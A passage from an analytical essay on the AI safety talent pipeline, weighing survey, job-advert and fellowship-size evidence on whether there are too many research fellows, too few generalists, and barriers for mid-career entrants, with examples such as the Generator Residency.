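*Survey results* (2025), a larger survey by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a different answer. The 38 respondents, who run AI safety organisations, had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Research supervisors were not on the list. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Teichman spoke mostly to people concerned with technical research, whereas someone running a whole organisation may feel the lack of a chief of staff more.

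The same leaders named several programmes when 80,000 Hours asked how newcomers could prepare. BlueDot's courses came first and MATS third, and the list also included ERA and Pivotal. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background for most jobs, except those in technical research, the subject most of these fellowships teach.

Job advertisements are a useful check on what employers say. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. A role counted as early-career if its title included the word "fellow", so some of the four may not have been permanent jobs. But many employers hire through people they know and never advertise, and a single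 day's vacancies are weak evidence of a year's hiring.

Interviews with employers are good evidence of why they reject people, because they made the decisions, but much weaker evidence of how many fellows the field needs. Employers gain from a bigger pool of applicants whatever happens to those they turn down, and they pay for hardly any of the applicants' training. Teichman called his study a synthesis of impressions and did not count vacancies. Finding out whether there are too many fellows would require comparing the number who finish each year and look for work with the number of posts they could realistically fill.

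### How many fellows finish in a year

The usual estimate of the number of fellows comes from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, a post published in April 2026 by Constellation and Kairos, which supports university groups and runs training programmes. They expected research fellowships to have 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They took the figure from a separate analysis that combined public and private information with projections from data up to late 2024.

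The total includes remote and part-time programmes, so it is a poor measure of how many people leave a full-time job or degree for a fellowship. A footnote lists 20 programmes, including MATS, Astra, Anthropic, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA, as well as two part-time programmes, AI Safety Camp and SPAR. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round, up from about 300 in late 2025. Two rounds of those sizes would come to more than 800 people, about a third of the top estimate.

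The six in-person programmes probably account for several hundred of the year's fellows. The estimated total also counts people twice if they finish SPAR and start at MATS in the same year, but it leaves out OpenAI's fellowship and predates SPAR's latest expansion.

Even several hundred is a lot for a field of a few thousand researchers. Many part-time participants are students who don't need a job yet, but in-person fellows have usually given up something to attend, and most will want work or an extension when they finish.

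### The case for starting new programmes

Tilman Räuker of Pivotal argues that the field should start more programmes because the existing ones would miss many good people however large they became. Some people can't relocate or work full-time, or need more financial security. Others assume that programmes like MATS or Astra aren't for them. A historian, for example, might never consider applying to a fellowship full of machine learning engineers. Räuker suggests programmes for narrower groups, such as consultants, historians, quantitative traders, debaters and people who write open-source software.

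Räuker also thinks new programmes attract people who trust the organisers and are willing to take a risk, because applicants can't yet rely on the programme's reputation. From his experience in the first cohort of ARENA and as an organiser of Pivotal's first fellowship, he suspects that such people do somewhat better in AI safety. Two cohorts are limited evidence, which he seems to recognise, since he asks for somebody to analyse the question across fellowships.

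Räuker does not oppose expanding MATS and Astra. He calls their growth "clearly part of" the effort to enlarge the field. Later in the same sentence he describes his post as a case against it, but this makes sense only if he left out the word "not".

He raises two objections to his own view. Nobody knows how many people the field loses because they feel out of place, and someone already worried about AI might apply to MATS anyway. Established programmes also attract people who care about prestige, which a new one can't offer. A critic added that more varied fellowships may well bring in a wider range of people but not be the best use of extra money or another organiser. Another 20 places at MATS might produce more good researchers than a new programme for 20 historians.

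A new programme could ask the people it accepts whether they had applied, or would have applied, to an existing one. If 15 out of 20 had never considered MATS or Astra, and most of those 15 were doing useful work two years later, Räuker would have a strong argument. If MATS had recently rejected 15 of the 20, the new programme would mainly have added capacity, which might be worth having but which MATS could also have added. The cost per person also matters, because a new programme has to find its own staff, office and mentors.

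### Too few jobs or too few people to create them

Another critic doubts that either kind of expansion would help, arguing that the field lacks the money for enough paid posts, so newly trained people will find no job, lose most of what they learned, and leave. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* likewise says that not many senior jobs are unfilled for lack of good enough candidates, because "there isn't enough money."

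Ryan Kidd's growth figures in *AI safety undervalues founders* could support either side. Applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year from prospective fellows and 2.2 from mentors, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25. At that last rate, the field would be about six times larger in eight years, well short of the tenfold growth Kidd considers the minimum worth discussing. He concludes that the field needs more training programmes and more founders. A sceptic could reply that applications are growing much faster than jobs, and that another fellowship would increase the number of people waiting for one.

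Oliver Habryka also objected to rapid growth in itself. Kidd thought programmes and funders could protect quality by keeping their standards high. Habryka answered that the people a field attracts and then rejects will feel entitled to its resources, which worsens the gaming he worried about. Kidd had not felt much pressure of this kind from rejected applicants. But an applicant who fooled MATS would not have been rejected, so Kidd might not notice the problem Habryka described.

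Money may be less scarce than the critics think. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which is partly a job advertisement for Coefficient Giving, argues that a good deal of funding sits unused because too few people can assess proposals. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. For a fellow looking for work, unused funding has much the same effect as a shortage, but the remedy is different, because the field would need more grantmakers, and more founders for them to fund, before it could employ many more researchers.

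Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving goes further in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She thinks many of the people who now take the last few jobs at places like Redwood, METR and the UK AI Security Institute could do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring others into the field. This would leave research jobs open for other people, but it would also take some capable people out of the research teams where they might have become supervisors.

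Critics could make their case by showing that fellows with good references leave AI safety because they can't find paid work. Placement rates of around 80% give little sign of this so far, but they mostly cover people who finished before the recent growth. Defenders of expansion would need to show that employers have unfilled, funded research posts and that recent fellows could do the work without much supervision. Teichman's interviews suggest that finding fellows who need so little supervision is the harder part.

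### Researchers and everyone else

Chris Clay, the analyst who counted second fellowships on LinkedIn, thinks the programmes train the wrong mix of people. Clay found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who did not plan to become researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Someone who is good at research but would be outstanding in government may fail to get a research fellowship and give up, or get one and spend years in work that suits them less.

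Kairos and Constellation, which have more experience of hiring, make a similar argument after talking to about 30 senior leaders in six months. They say a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or chief of staff may draw hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. They call the people needed for these roles generalists. By their count, seven non-research fellowships would have about 300 fellows in 2026.

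Those figures imply roughly seven or eight research fellows for each fellow in other work. Kairos and Constellation also estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other work, a similar ratio. So the training figures alone don't show an imbalance. The numbers of suitable applicants per vacancy are better evidence, but they come partly from anecdotes, and the organisations reporting them were launching a programme to solve the problem.

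80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) suggests that people avoid operations and management jobs partly because they can seem less exciting than working directly on the problem, even though a good manager makes several other people more effective.

Clay's argument is weaker when the job involves managing researchers. Clay compared a MATS alumnus who had risen to research manager with an experienced technology manager who came to AI safety later, and thought employers would unfairly prefer the alumnus. One person who had done a lot of hiring replied that they would prefer the alumnus, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give the technology manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematics researcher who had worked in the civil service agreed, having tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff, all of whom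 dropped out. The supervisors missing from Teichman's account would therefore have to come mostly from research, and so from programmes like MATS, though grantmakers and programme managers would not.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, a three-month programme at Constellation that ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. It differed from a research fellowship mainly in how the work started. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing their own project proposals, with advice from experienced generalists. They then carried out a project with a budget, alone or in a group, and some could continue for another three months.

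*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort's work. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent much of the time recruiting. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis organised an eight-day programme in Washington to introduce 15 technical people to government policy. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that they typically got no training for the role, and began testing workshops for them. Hajj's project comes closest to addressing the shortage that Teichman found, though managing people is only part of supervising research.

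Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will find a full-time one within 12 months of finishing. Their deadline is August 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Kairos already describes the first cohort as successful and is hiring someone to lead the programme.

Other organisers moved in the same direction. MATS opened its track for founders and field-builders, and a group of early-career generalists started planning a London programme called Gen Stream. They describe it as an earlier step that complements the Generator Residency, which runs once a year in America. They warn that the first cohort may not go ahead without enough suitable people. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, including more workshops and Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants.

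Kairos still backs junior people, however. It used to think that the most promising participants in its programmes (about the top tenth at SPAR) needed one to three years to start having an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. This is consistent with Teichman's finding if employers are competing for a few exceptional juniors but have no time to train the rest.

### Experienced people who cannot get in

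*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships suit people early in their careers but not mid-career professionals, who have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months' work, with no guarantee of anything afterwards. It proposes finding experienced people by their record and inviting them to a short workshop. Those who want to change careers would then get a grant and an introduction to a possible co-founder.

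Two people connected with the Generator Residency tried the first part of this with Praxis, a weekend of talks about AI safety. Instead of taking applications, they used competition results to choose 40 leading debaters and invited them.

One sceptical reader thought the obstacles might be useful because they keep out people who are not really committed, but conceded that family responsibilities can stop committed people too. The reader also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt a bad strategy. The proposal assumes that an experienced person could learn enough about AI safety from a week of reading and a weekend workshop. This is hard to reconcile with Kairos and Constellation's view that most generalist jobs need a good understanding of the field.

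The fellowships reach some mid-career people, such as the experienced engineers at LASR Labs, but a public health official or lawyer with 20 years' experience has fewer places to apply.

Interviews with experienced applicants complicate the idea that experience is scarce. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up to an earlier series, draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders or recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, technology, government and operations. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started their own projects.

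One employer received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Others said that impressive candidates did surprisingly badly in practical tests. Most of the 18 interviewees had come forward after reading the earlier article about problems with recruitment, so the sample probably over-represents people with frustrating experiences.

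The field can be short of senior researchers while turning away senior people of other kinds. A former head of operations can't supervise an interpretability project, however experienced they are. Other jobs are harder to judge, because the applicant believes they could do the work and the employer would rather leave the job vacant than risk hiring them. Interviewers can't tell from their accounts who is right. An employer could find out by giving a few experienced outsiders a short paid trial and comparing their work with that of people it already knew.

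The Generator residents Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton planned a smaller experiment called Lateral Workshop, a funded three-day event for mid-career and senior professionals in Berkeley from 11 to 13 September 2026. It was designed to introduce them to possible employers and career-transition grants, with support afterwards. People can attend without resigning from their jobs, so the workshop can reach those who would never apply for a fellowship, though they still face the same career decision when they go home.
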